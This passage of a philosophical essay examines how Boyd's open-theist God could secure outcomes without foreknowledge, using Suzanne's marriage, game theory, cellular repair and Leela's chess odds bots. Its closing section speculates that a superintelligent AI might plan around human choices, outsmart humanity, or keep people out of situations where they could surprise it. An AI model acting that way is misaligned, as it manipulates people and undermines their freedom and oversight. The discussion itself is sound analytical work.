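| 13 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

A plan is much more likely to succeed if other people can replace those who refuse. Going from five valleys to forty hardly matters if each valley also has three more people to ask. But none of these figures guarantees success, because the letter stops if everyone in a single valley refuses, however willing people in the later valleys would have been.

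Grössl thinks that the coming of Jesus depended on a chain like this. Boyd wrote in 2001 that God could guarantee some central events of Jesus's life and death. Grössl replies that the incarnation, in which God became human, needed the cooperation of Jesus's mother Mary and of many generations of the people of Israel, so God could not guarantee it or the salvation that Christians believe followed from it. Since Jesus had to be born before anyone could crucify him, his argument is also a problem for the claim that God had settled the crucifixion from the beginning.

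Boyd could say that another woman might have taken Mary's place, and that another family or even another nation might have taken Israel's. That would improve the odds, as extra people in a valley do. But the valley model oversimplifies history by fixing the number of people available in each valley. A generation that abandons its faith may leave fewer candidates in the next, and God cannot replace those missing candidates as easily as the authorities could have replaced Judas.

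Knowing people's settled characters would not help God much over such a long period either. Grössl allows that God might guarantee some short-term developments by knowing what people with strongly formed characters will do, but he denies that God could know in this way how a whole culture will develop.

### Suzanne's marriage

Boyd's best-known example in *God of the Possible* is about a woman he calls Suzanne, and ReKnew's *When God's "Plan A" Falls Through, What's Next?* (2015) adapts the passage. From her early teens, Suzanne prayed daily to become a missionary in Taiwan and to marry a man who shared that hope. At college she met such a man, and they courted for three and a half years. When he proposed, she did not accept at once, and they spent several months fasting, praying and consulting their parents, their pastor and their friends, who all thought the marriage was God's will. Then,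 while praying, Suzanne felt an overwhelming joy and peace that she took as God's confirmation.

Two years into their missionary training, she discovered that her husband was having an affair. Over the next three years, despite counselling, he repeatedly repented and then resumed the affair. He lost his faith and became violent, once fracturing her cheekbone, and then filed for divorce and left her for the other woman. Two weeks later, she found that she was pregnant. She could not understand how God could answer a lifetime of prayer by leading her to a man he knew would do this.

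Boyd suggested to her that God had not known. When God confirmed the marriage, her husband was a good man and the couple's prospects were very good. He then changed through a series of free choices, resisting God's attempts to restore him. Boyd told her that God now regretted the confirmation, as he had regretted making Saul king of Israel. The decision had been good but had turned out badly. Boyd reports that this explanation eventually restored her faith and her love for God.

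By then Suzanne no longer felt drawn to Taiwan, but Boyd says that God always has "a plan B and a plan C". If God had only wanted a couple to go to Taiwan, he could have sent another. But he had also chosen this marriage for Suzanne, and only her husband could keep his side of it. Once her husband had finally left, God could respond as well as possible to what remained, but no response could bring about the marriage God had confirmed.

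Boyd adds that God can weave a failed plan into the next one so beautifully that the later plan may look like the original. If that is right, Suzanne could not tell from a happy later life whether God had intended it all along. That life would also not fully make up for the years of betrayal and violence she had been through.

God could not rely on the goodness of Suzanne's husband as he could rely on Peter's cowardice, because the husband's goodness had not become a settled part of his character. According to Boyd's argument from infinite intelligence, God had prepared for the affair as thoroughly as if it were certain, so he knew it was possible when he gave Suzanne his confirmation. The confirmation could therefore only have meant that the marriage was a good choice, not that it would last.

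### Trusting the next piece of advice

Ware objected that Suzanne had no reason to expect God to do better next time. Boyd replies in *Christian Love and Academic Dialogue* that nobody has an "infallible guarantee" that a marriage will turn out well, and that Ware knows this too. He compares God to an executive who gives her most important account to an accountant with an excellent record. If the accountant acts irresponsibly and out of character, she may regret choosing him, but she still chose the best person available.

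Ware also thinks that open theism gives God false beliefs, since the Bible describes God as expecting things that did not happen. Boyd answers that expecting something means judging it probable, and that God would have been wrong only if he had been certain.

Both replies are sound but incomplete, and they suggest a more direct answer to Ware's question. Suppose God's advice about marriage turned out well nineteen times in twenty. One person in twenty would have an experience like Suzanne's, but the next piece of advice would be as reliable as before. Suzanne should trust it as much as she would trust an extremely good forecast, which gives her less assurance than she thought she had when she married. The figure is invented, and she has no list of God's past recommendations from which to work out the real one.

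Ware also objects that if God's guidance can change, believers must keep asking whether it still holds and cannot tell whether to persevere when things get hard. Sanders accepts this as a fair description of open theism but says that Calvinists have the same problem. In their view, God may have ordained that someone should start a job and later give it up, so they too have to keep asking.

Tabletalk (2003), a magazine that defends the Calvinist view, argues that there is no comfort in a God who is "just as surprised as you" and then offers a plan B. Boyd would reject the word "surprised", since he holds that God has anticipated every possibility. The magazine's main point, though, is that believers can bear uncertainty because God has none. It quotes the Heidelberg Catechism, a sixteenth-century Protestant statement of faith, which teaches that not a hair can fall from a believer's head without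 God's will and that all things must work together for her salvation.

This assures Suzanne that God had a reason for what she went through, which Boyd does not. Friends had already told her a version of it, that God had led her down this path to humble her, and Boyd thinks this theology drove her to despair. It would not tell her what to expect from another marriage either, because although Ware's God could make one last, she could not know beforehand whether he had chosen to.

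## Incentives, backups and last-resort intervention

On Boyd's account, God gave Suzanne good advice about her marriage and then had to leave the outcome to her husband. A planner who wants to do more than advise can change what people stand to gain or lose by their choices. Alan Rhoda proposed this in a 2009 essay, "Beyond the Chess Master Analogy". According to The Gospel Coalition's *Creation Made Free*, a review of the book containing the essay, he criticises several other open theist models of providence before offering his own. *Googol-part Fugue* (Lee, 2013), which attacks Rhoda's model, describes it as one in which God could guide people's decisions through cycles of rewards and punishments, and so have some control over history without foreknowledge.

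Rhoda took the mechanism from the theory of moves, a version of game theory developed by the American political scientist Steven Brams. Many of its ideas go back to *Superior Beings*, in which Brams asked how a being with God's powers would fare in games against ordinary people.

### The grandmother's car

Game theorists often suppose that two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. In the theory of moves, the players start from an existing situation and can change it. Under the rules given in the mathematics magazine Plus, either player may move first by switching to a different choice, the other may respond, and they alternate until the player whose turn it is decides not to switch. The players care only about the final situation.

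Suppose Leo can visit his grandmother on Sundays or stay away, and she can lend him her car for the week or keep it. She is glad to lend it if he visits but hates lending it if he doesn't. Leo would most like to have the car without visiting. The table shows how each of them ranks the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the grandmother's ranking first.

| | Leo visits | Leo stays away |
|---|---|---|
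| She lends the car | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| She keeps the car | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If they chose only once, Leo would stay away, because he does better that way whether or not she lends him the car. She would expect this and keep the car. Both would get their second-worst outcome, although both would rather he visited and had the car.

Under the theory of moves, they can get out of this situation if Leo thinks ahead. If he starts visiting, he will briefly have his worst outcome, visits without a car. But his grandmother will then lend it to him, because that gives her the best outcome. If he then stopped visiting, she would take the car back and they would be where they started, so he does best to start visiting and carry on. His grandmother should not move first, because if she lends him the car while he is staying away, he has what he most wants and no reason to change.

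This reasoning assumes that play ends if it returns to the start. Leo might hope to keep going round instead, visiting until he gets the car and staying away until he loses it. Brams (1983), in *Omnipotence*, considers a player with "moving power", who can keep moving after the other has to stop. If the grandmother has this power, Leo has to stop on one of his own turns. His turns come when he is staying away without the car, which he ranks 2, and when he is visiting and has it, which he ranks 3. He does better to stop when he is visiting and has the car, which is also his grandmother's favourite outcome. A God who never tires or dies could outlast anyone in this way.

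The grandmother also does not need to foresee Leo's choices, because she can wait to hand over the keys until he is at the door.

Foreknowledge can even be a disadvantage. *Game theory and omniscience* argues that omniscience helps a player in some games and harms her in others. The usual example of harm is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If everyone knows that one driver can foresee what her opponent will do, her opponent can keep going straight, because the first driver will foresee this and swerve to save her life.

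### Mr Spock and Captain Kirk

Lee doubts that an open theist is entitled to use game theory at all, and he illustrates why with two characters from *Star Trek*. Mr Spock always chooses what promises the best results given his information, so an observer with the same information could work out what he would do. Captain Kirk is more like a person with libertarian freedom, since not even God can be certain what he will choose. Lee says a game theorist must therefore call Kirk less than rational, and without rational players game theory "simply cannot apply".

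A good objection to the grandmother's plan is that she gets her way only if Leo prefers his second-best outcome to his second-worst and acts on that preference. If he has libertarian freedom, he can walk everywhere for forty years out of pride. Moving power does not prevent this, because although it may force Leo to stop somewhere, he is free to stop at an outcome she doesn't want.

The same dependence appears in one of Brams's biblical examples. In the book of Joshua, Rahab, a prostitute in Jericho, hides two Israelite spies in her house. She agrees to protect them if they will spare her family when the Israelites take the city. In *Biblical Games*, Brams (2024) works backwards from the end. If Rahab keeps her word, the spies can save her, which is best for everyone, or let her die, which dishonours them and is only their second-best outcome. If she betrays them, Joshua will punish her rather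 than look weak, and she gets her second-worst outcome. So she does best to keep the bargain, and the threat of revenge helps to hold her to it. But Brams admits that if either side acts irrationally, the other gets its worst outcome, so Rahab could have made the rational choice to hide the spies and still died.

Lee goes too far, however, when he says that game theory cannot apply without rational players. His objection applies to plans that rely on people's interests to steer them, but not to a plan that works whatever other people choose, such as the mountain guide's route through Z. A God who had a plan of the second kind would not need to steer people.

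Incentives can also be useful without making anyone predictable. According to Lee, Rhoda claims only "some degree" of providence, and rewards that usually work may be enough for that.

Rational players are also not always as predictable as Mr Spock. If two options are equally good, a rational player has no reason to choose one over the other. Lee imagines a perfected humanity in heaven that always chooses the best, but he has to add a rule for picking among equally good options to make their choices completely predictable. In Matching Pennies, a rational player should choose heads or tails at random, because an opponent who could predict his choices would beat him every time.

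Lee thinks Rhoda's model might better support compatibilism. Someone might reliably carry out God's intentions while thinking only of his own interests, just as self-interested people benefit society through Adam Smith's "invisible hand". Open theists cannot accept this as an account of friendship with God, since they think friendship requires libertarian freedom.

Even if everyone responds to incentives, incentives cannot by themselves create friendship. The car may get Leo to visit his grandmother every Sunday, but it cannot make him fond of her. She can hope that he will come to enjoy the visits for their own sake, as children sometimes come to enjoy piano lessons their parents bribed them to take. Rewards might serve God's central purpose in this indirect way, by bringing people into situations where friendship could begin, though it would still be up to them whether it did.

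### Spare copies and repairs

Ryan Mullins and Emanuela Sani think open theists have neglected what they call divine risk management. In a 2021 passage that Grössl quotes, they urge open theists to "stop playing up how much risk God takes" and to explain how he reduces it. They suggest that God has a contingency plan for every possible free action, and look to living cells for a model of how such plans might work.

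A human cell makes about 120,000 mistakes when it copies its DNA before dividing, and it repairs most of them. Humans also have two copies of each gene, so if one is damaged, the other may still work. To make proteins, a cell first copies the instructions from its DNA into a related molecule, RNA. It then checks the RNA and destroys faulty copies. One of the systems that does this destroys between 5 and 20 per cent of the copies, depending on the organism and the type of cell. Some biologists think that cells attack almost all RNA by default and spare only the copies with protective features.

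Mullins and Sani argue that God could use similar methods to secure friendship with human beings. But some DNA copying errors in cells survive both rounds of repair, and a few lead to cancer. Spares and repairs make failure rarer but do not rule it out, and spares help much less if one cause can damage them all.

The comparison also does not hold for how failures are handled. A cell can destroy a faulty piece of RNA and make another, because any sound copy will do. If God destroyed everyone who refused him, he would reduce the number of refusals without gaining any friends.

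Mullins and Sani call a history in which God's most central purpose fails a "dark timeline". This happens if either everyone refuses God's friendship or something prevents everyone from accepting it. Most of the safeguards they propose deal better with obstacles than with refusals.

God could begin with the human mind, giving people reason, emotion, empathy and the ability to recognise other minds, perhaps including an innate awareness of God. Nobody could accept God's friendship without these capacities, so providing them removes one way in which his purpose could fail. People could still refuse, because someone can fully understand what another person is offering and not want it.

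God could also send prophets to correct people who are going astray, and send several in case one fails. A successful prophet founds a community whose rituals go on correcting people after his death. But a prophet with libertarian freedom can refuse to go, and his listeners can ignore him. Mullins and Sani also suggest that God could appear in person, which would remove the need for a willing prophet, but people could still ignore God.

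If God appeared spectacularly enough, nobody might be able to doubt that he exists. Grössl thinks God has to avoid this, because people should be free to believe in him or not. The philosopher John Hick used the term "epistemic distance" for the idea that God does not make himself too obvious. If Hick and Grössl are right, God cannot keep sending clearer messages until everyone is convinced. Convincing everyone also wouldn't guarantee that they came to God, just as Leo stays away from his grandmother although he has no doubt that she exists.

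Mullins and Sani also count death as a safeguard. They draw on the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who says that God lets people suffer on earth for only about eighty years. Death therefore stops earthly suffering from going on so long that it turns everyone against God. Grössl notes that death also limits how much harm any one person can do, since even the worst tyrant dies. God can guarantee these limits whatever people choose, because nobody has the power to live for ever. But many people become bitter in far less than eighty years, and someone may die just as she begins to change her mind.

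God could give people further chances after death, in purgatory or through reincarnation, so that nobody would lose God's friendship merely by dying too soon. Mullins and Sani suggest that an open theist could argue that everyone would accept it after enough lives. But as with repeated offers in this life, nothing ensures that anyone accepts.

Grössl also mentions that the threshold for acceptance might be lower. Instead of actively entering into friendship with God during their lives, people might only need to not reject his grace, which could then transform them after death into people who love him. Similarly, a host who expects every guest who has not declined, instead of only those who have accepted, will probably have more people at dinner because guests often forget to reply, but they can all still decline.

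Mullins and Sani say that God's plan rules out dark timelines, because he would intervene if history began heading towards one. Any guarantee would have to come from this last-resort intervention.

### Freedom with conditions attached

Open theists accept that God has the power to intervene. Rhoda includes this power in his definition of theism, partly to exclude process theism, which holds that God can influence the world only by persuasion. Open theists disagree about whether God can use this power on people he has made free, and Grössl divides them into rigorous and non-rigorous open theists.

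The rigorous ones hold that freedom is not real if God can revoke it whenever someone misuses it. Grössl connects this with Kant's idea of autonomy, or self-government. If someone else may overrule you whenever you choose badly, he is in charge of you even when he does not intervene. The rigorous ones also object to God changing the results of free choices, since people cannot govern themselves unless they can roughly predict the results of their actions.

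The non-rigorous ones think God can alter the consequences of a choice without undermining the person's freedom, provided that the person can never find out. Grössl compares the dispute to a debate about choices that have a backup, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt began in 1969. Suppose a device in Ruth's brain would make her answer the telephone if she were about to let it ring. She decides on her own to answer, so the device does nothing. Frankfurt argued that someone like Ruth is responsible for what she does even though she could not have done otherwise.

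Even if he is right about responsibility, Ruth lacks libertarian freedom while the device is in place, because she cannot leave the telephone unanswered. An open theist who thinks that friendship needs libertarian freedom therefore cannot use such a device to secure it. A God who leaves the choice alone and changes its consequences is easier to defend. For example, if Ruth leaves the telephone unanswered, God can arrange for the caller to meet her in the street an hour later.

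Altering the consequences of a choice does sometimes seem to make the choice worthless. Suppose a club secretary lets the members vote in secret and then announces whatever result he thinks best. The members voted freely, but they did not decide anything. If God altered the consequences of every important choice, people would be in the same position, and keeping them from finding out would make it worse. Other alterations are harmless. When a lifeguard rescues a swimmer who ignored the warning flag, we do not usually say that the swimmer's decision was never free. The rigorous view is too strict if it treats both cases alike.

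Boyd's position falls between the two. He claims that free will is irrevocable, but in *Satan and the Problem of Evil* he held that people's responsibility is irrevocable only to the extent that they are self-determining. Their freedom has limits, and Boyd says that God can sometimes use coercive power, as he does in the Bible when he acts in the world on his own.

These statements are consistent if the limits were part of the gift from the beginning. A landlord who lets a cottage for five years cannot evict the tenant in the third year, but he can take it back at the end of the fifth without breaking his word. The cottage was still really hers for those five years.

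But fixed limits would not let God respond whenever things went badly. If the tenant starts burning the floorboards in the third year, a lease that ends in the fifth does not help the landlord. A clause ending the lease as soon as she damages the cottage would give him more security, but she would then have the cottage only while she behaved, and rigorous open theists reject that kind of condition. Boyd has to say which kind of limit he means. Unconditional limits fit better with his claim that free will is irrevocable, while conditional ones would be more useful to a God who wants to rescue history from disaster.

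God could also give people less freedom from the start, so that he would have less reason to override it later. Grössl suggests that habits, upbringing and random events in the brain may settle many of our decisions, and that it is enough to be free at some moments in our lives. Fewer free choices would mean fewer possible histories, and God could arrange for fewer of them to end badly. But he could not remove the free choice to accept his friendship without giving up the friendship too, so everyone might still refuse it.

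### The price of keeping the power to intervene

Suppose God reserves the right to stop anyone who is about to destroy the human race. Many people would be glad of this and would not feel any less free. But it makes the evils that God has allowed harder to explain. Open theists often say that God permits evil because he will not interfere with human freedom. Grössl asks why, if God is willing to interfere in one case, he has not prevented genocides, when he could have saved the freedom of many people by limiting that of a few.

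An open theist could answer that God intervenes only when his whole project is in danger. This rule is clear, but it offers little comfort to the victims of a massacre that leaves the rest of humanity unharmed. The non-rigorous view has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If God can secretly improve the consequences of evil choices without affecting anyone's freedom, he could have let a poisoner freely decide to kill and then made the poison harmless.

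Rigorous open theists avoid this problem because they do not think God can intervene in such cases, but their view leaves him very little room to act. Grössl points out that God could have intervened much more when there were only a few early humans, each with little freedom. Now there are billions of people, and their choices affect the whole planet. Grössl quotes Hasker, who thinks the amount of special intervention consistent with God's purposes "may be rather small", and too little to make much difference to the balance of good and evil.

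God might still slightly alter random processes to correct results that nobody intended or could have foreseen. If a careful driver is about to skid on ice she could not have noticed, he might keep her on the road without interfering with anything she chose. He could not do the same for a drunk driver, because she is to blame for not foreseeing the accident. Grössl doubts that there are enough such opportunities for God to guide history. The disasters that open theists most want God to prevent, such as a nuclear war, are also mostly things that somebody chooses to bring about.

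Grössl prefers a solution in which God acts through people who agree to it. In some prayers, believers ask God to use them as his instruments, which gives him permission to influence their thoughts. Grössl suggests that God might do this without breaking the laws of physics, by acting through events in the brain that those laws leave undetermined. God would then take back, with people's consent, some of the power he gave up when he made them free. The more believers there are, and the more influential their positions, the more God can do.

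This preserves freedom, but it makes God's power depend on the cooperation he is trying to secure. He would have the least influence when nearly everyone had turned against him, which is when he would need it most. Working through willing people may be effective, but it cannot protect against the possibility that everyone refuses, because he would then have nobody to work through.

Grössl accepts that God cannot guarantee his purposes in this way, but says we may believe that God has by now gained enough influence to guide humanity towards a good future. He also says that open theists have no guarantee against the corruption of the Church, since its leaders might only pretend to submit to God's will. These remarks are compatible if God can guide humanity only as long as enough people let him.

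An open theist therefore has to decide whether God reserves the right to step in. If God does, his ends are more secure, but people are somewhat less free, and it becomes harder to explain why he has not stepped in more often. Human freedom is unconditional if he gives up that right, but he can then no longer guarantee even that the human race survives.

John Sanders holds that God could end his project and halt all sin. That would cap the harm, but it would not bring anyone into friendship with him. Less drastic interventions could secure more. A God willing to override people's choices could prevent a nuclear war, remove a tyrant who controlled what everyone heard, and keep the human race going for as long as he liked. He could ensure that people always had the chance to accept his friendship, but he could not guarantee that anyone would accept it, which is what he most wants.

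## Chess engines that start the game a piece down

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener asked whether a creator can play a serious game with its own creature. In the book of Job and in *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the devil over human beings. If God is all-powerful and made the devil, the contest looks like a sham. Wiener thought a limited creator, at least, could play such a game and lose. His example was a checkers program that learned to beat Arthur Samuel, the engineer who wrote it.

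Checkers is a draw with perfect play, so Samuel could lose only by making mistakes, and a creator who made none would not have lost. The case is harder for a creator who starts from a position that even perfect play cannot save. Chess players can set this up by removing one of the stronger player's pieces before the game, which they call giving odds.

### A knight, a rook or a queen

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program, far stronger than any human, that learned by playing against itself. Since late 2023 its developers have run versions of it on Lichess that start without a knight, and they later added versions that start without a rook or a queen. Nobody has proved that these starting positions are lost against perfect play, but strong players have little doubt that they are.

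A player rated 200 points above an opponent by the International Chess Federation (FIDE) is expected to score about 76 per cent, counting a draw as half a point. Many grandmasters are rated 2500 to 2600, and the world's best are above 2700.

| Date | Opponent | Leela starts without | Opponent's time | Points, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara (2688) | a knight | 3 to 5 min, plus 1 to 3 s a move | 3–7 |
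| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | a knight | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang (close to Navara's rating) | a knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin (2473) | a knight | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana (world number two) | a knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura, elite grandmaster | a knight | 3 min + 2 s | 14–2 |
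| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | a rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem (average 2166) | a rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong (over 2700 in fast chess) | its queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

The scores for Navara and Liang come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the bots, reported the results against Benjamin and Caruana in the forum discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass 2025), and those against Nakamura in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman 2025). Nakamura's 12.5 per cent at knight odds was a good result. According to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*, other players in the world's top fifty had scored 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, with no wins.

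An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, won three games, drew eight and lost ten in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. Leela's developers got much better results by changing how the program models its opponent.

### Playing for mistakes

An ordinary engine plans by assuming that its opponent will find the best replies. This is worst-case planning, or maximin, which means choosing the plan whose worst possible result is best. It works well in a level position, but in a lost one every move loses against the best replies, so the assumption gives little basis for choosing among them.

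In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Kaufman discusses a position in which Black can either give up a rook or allow a checkmate that White can reach only through a sacrifice. He thinks Black should allow the checkmate, because even a grandmaster might miss it, whereas giving up the rook is like resigning. When two moves do equally well against perfect play, he prefers the one with the better expected result, which may depend on the opponent.

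The first odds bot accounted for its opponent with a setting called contempt. Leela normally estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains that contempt adjusts these estimates for a difference in strength between the players. The developers entered ratings of 3300 for Leela and 2800 for the human, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023).

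This worked less well at larger handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that when the bishops were missing, the program's neural network seemed to act as if they were still on the board. The developers therefore trained new networks on knight-odds games between the contempt version and an engine that imitates strong human players. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) describes the unofficial match in which one of these networks produced the result against Lenderman.

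In odds games, Leela played better when it examined more positions before each move, but past a certain point, examining more made it play worse. With more search, it found better replies for its opponent, so it rejected traps that a human would have fallen into.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) solved this by limiting how much the search can improve the imagined opponent. Suppose Leela has tested a trap ten times. The opponent makes an obvious capture in six tests, retreats in three, and in one finds a quiet move that refutes the trap. An ordinary search would discover that the quiet move is best, use it in nearly all later tests, and drop the trap. Joshi's method freezes the proportions at six, three and one, while Leela's own moves continue to improve. If the trap wins against the capture and the retreat, it now counts as winning nine times in ten.

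Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent. When the program examined 800 positions per move, the ordinary search won 35 per cent of the games and the new one won 58 per cent. At 20,000 positions, the ordinary search won 25 per cent and the new one won 82 per cent. Both methods had the same handicap and amount of search, so the difference came from expecting an imperfect opponent.

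Leela also tries to keep the position complicated. Kaufman points out that being behind nine units of material to eight is better than being behind five to four, so the player giving odds should usually avoid even exchanges. Leela does make some exchanges. In *GM David Navara*, Sadler (2024) shows it trading off an opponent's most active pieces so that its own pawns can hem in the rest. Sadler, a grandmaster who commentated on the match, thinks that at odds, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving away a few pawns as well.

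### How the human can win

Navara prepared for his match by playing through more than 250 of Leela's games and set himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid lasting weaknesses, and watch the clock. These rules are close to the opposite of what Leela aims for. In the games he won, he gave it almost no chance to create complications.

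An amateur in the forum discussion of Nakamura's matches used a cruder method. He blocked the position with pawns and moved his king back and forth between two squares while Leela, a rook down, searched for a breakthrough. One of these games ended in a draw after 125 moves. He drew five of his fourteen games and lost the other nine.

In Jerusalem, human players often failed to beat the engine even with an extra rook and an hour and a half on the clock. Kaufman checked the humans' moves with another engine. Everyone who won at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The losing players rarely made obvious blunders. They overlooked something in a complicated position, which made the game close, and then lost through smaller errors.

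Keeping a game going is effective because small chances of error accumulate over many moves. Suppose a human has to make seventy moves without a serious error, and has a 1 per cent chance of making one on each move. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99<sup>70</sup>, or about 51 per cent. If complications or a shortage of time raise the chance per move to 3 per cent, the overall chance rises to 88 per cent. If careful play reduces the chance per move to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 7 per cent. Leela can lengthen the game and make each decision harder, but it cannot force the human to make an error.

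### More time and bigger handicaps

Extra thinking time helps the human far more than it helps Leela, which usually moves within a second or two. In its first months, the knight-odds bot won 178 games and drew two when its opponents had one minute plus one second per move. It did worse at longer time limits. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* concludes that anyone strong enough to win a slow game at knight odds has some "fair time control" at which the two sides are equal. Liang's match fits this. He lost six and drew four of his ten games at three minutes plus two seconds per move, but won one and drew three of the others.

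The clearest comparison is at rook odds. Leela scored 75 per cent against players in the world's top fifty, mostly at three minutes plus two seconds a move. In Jerusalem it scored 71 per cent against players rated about 550 points lower who had roughly 24 times as long for a sixty-move game. The extra time made up for nearly all of the difference in skill.

In early 2026, Kaufman offered 300 dollars to the first strong titled player to get a winning score over thirty games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. At three minutes a game, Leela scored more than 86 per cent over the first 300 games against the strongest entrants. After Kaufman added a second per move, Leela's results dropped by over a hundred rating points, though the players' added experience may explain some of the drop. Even so, only Xiong came out ahead, after losing on his first day. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds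 Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that humans took more than 70 moves on average to beat the bot.

Larger handicaps also reduce Leela's score, though less than many people expected. Nakamura scored 12.5 per cent when Leela started without a knight and 32 per cent when it started without a rook. The two matches were not quite alike, because in the rook match Nakamura had the first move in eight of the fourteen games and Leela had slightly better hardware.

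In 2024 the developers estimated that each point of material Leela gives up lowers its rating by about 70 points, counting a knight as 3 points of material and a queen as 9. By that estimate, a player who scores 50 per cent when Leela starts without a knight should score about 92 per cent when it starts without its queen. This is only a rough guide, because Kaufman has since revised the values of the pieces.

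### Likely opponents and possible opponents

Leela wins from a lost position only when its opponent fails to follow a winning line. A better engine could set more tempting traps or learn a particular player's weaknesses. The current bots learned from a model of human players in general, according to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*. But even Boyd's infinitely intelligent planner could not make a lost position safe against every opponent.

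A plan made for likely opponents can also do worse than a cautious one if the actual opponent is different. Leela is set to play every opponent as if they were strong enough to score half the points at the given odds. In Jerusalem it therefore allowed early draws by repetition when the opening went badly, and weaker players, whom it might well have beaten, gladly accepted.

Joshi gives a more serious example from games in which the program played itself, with the imagined opponent frozen after only five looks. In a level position, ordinary search chose a rook move that kept the game level. Joshi's version pushed a pawn because the resulting position looked slightly favourable at first glance, but it was losing. An engine in a lost position has no safe result to give up when it gambles on a mistake, but here it gave up a secure draw.

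A planner with a strategy that works against every choice should therefore not give it up for one that works against most people. Without such a strategy, the planner has good reason to study what people are likely to do.

The evidence has weaknesses even as evidence about chess. Most matches were short, many opponents had only a few minutes on the clock, and the bots kept improving between matches. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that the Lichess records may overstate Leela's strength, since its author tends to win a little more often than those records predict.

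Unlike providence, chess also has fixed rules and players with opposed aims. Both players can see the whole position, so Leela always has a complete record of its opponent's moves. A human planner, by contrast, may face hidden facts and people who act in ways no rule book lists.

Leela's method also works only for some purposes. It wins when its human opponents overlook something, and a checkmate still counts if the loser immediately regrets his last move. But someone who accepted God's friendship only because he had missed what he was agreeing to would not have accepted it freely, so a God who wants friends could not win them by setting traps.

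## An AI that plans for every human choice

A superintelligent AI could try to do what Boyd's God does, securing good outcomes while leaving people to make their own choices. But Boyd's argument depends on God having unlimited attention. A computer, however fast, can do only a finite amount of work in a finite time, so it has to divide that time among the choices it plans for, just as a student with one week to revise for twenty questions has to divide the week.

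If ten people each choose among three options, the AI has 59,049 combinations to prepare for, and with a hundred people it has about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>. It can group combinations that need the same response, but it must then judge correctly which differences it can ignore.

Unlike the driver at the bridges, an AI has no complete list of what might happen. It has to make its own list from an imperfect model of the world, so somebody may do something that isn't on it. The AI also didn't create the world, so it can't add a route like Z to the mountain whenever it needs one. And engineers can't assume that a machine they have trained has good purposes, as both sides in the debate about providence assume God does.

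### Pinball, weather and people

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, imagine a superintelligence that has unlimited computing power but must still obey the laws of physics. They argue that some things would remain unpredictable even to this machine, because small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system. After about ten days, for example, a place's usual weather is a better guide than a forecast.

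AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works through a simpler case. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After twelve bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks. Launching the ball five times more precisely would make only one more bounce predictable.

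Chaos matters even to a contingency planner, because she has to know what each of her responses would lead to. The mountain guide can guarantee that the walker reaches the hut by way of Z only because she knows where the paths from P and Q go. If a storm might block either path, she can't guarantee it, even though she has planned for every choice the walker can make.

Still, chaos is a smaller obstacle to planning than to prediction, because some plans don't depend on a forecast. Someone who always carries an umbrella, for example, is prepared for rain without predicting it. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what an AI could do but argues that the limits would not stop it from outsmarting humanity. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader says that a well-behaved AI, asked to solve a problem, would offer plans that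 don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

Professional pinball players score mostly by keeping the ball in parts of the table where they can predict its path. This method is less attractive when applied to people, because an AI that used it would keep them out of situations in which they might surprise it.

According to Heninger and Johnson, single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not others, and it is unclear how much this chaos affects the brain as a whole. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. But the statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable even when its individual movements are not, so an AI might predict groups better than individuals, as insurers do.

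Computers can already predict some human choices. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of human cognition made by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of human behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) agrees that Centaur appears to predict the decisions of some of the people in the test data well, but raises theoretical doubts about whether it is a candidate for a unified theory of the mind. Such doubts matter even to a planner that only needs correct predictions, because a model that matches behaviour without capturing its causes may fail when circumstances change, and a powerful AI would be changing people's circumstances all the time. Predicting choices in psychology experiments is also weak evidence that anyone could have predicted what Suzanne's husband would do over five years.

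People can be predictable and still be free. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* proposes a "Toddler Test", in which a parent asks a toddler anything, knowing he will say no. The toddler says no to exercise his will.

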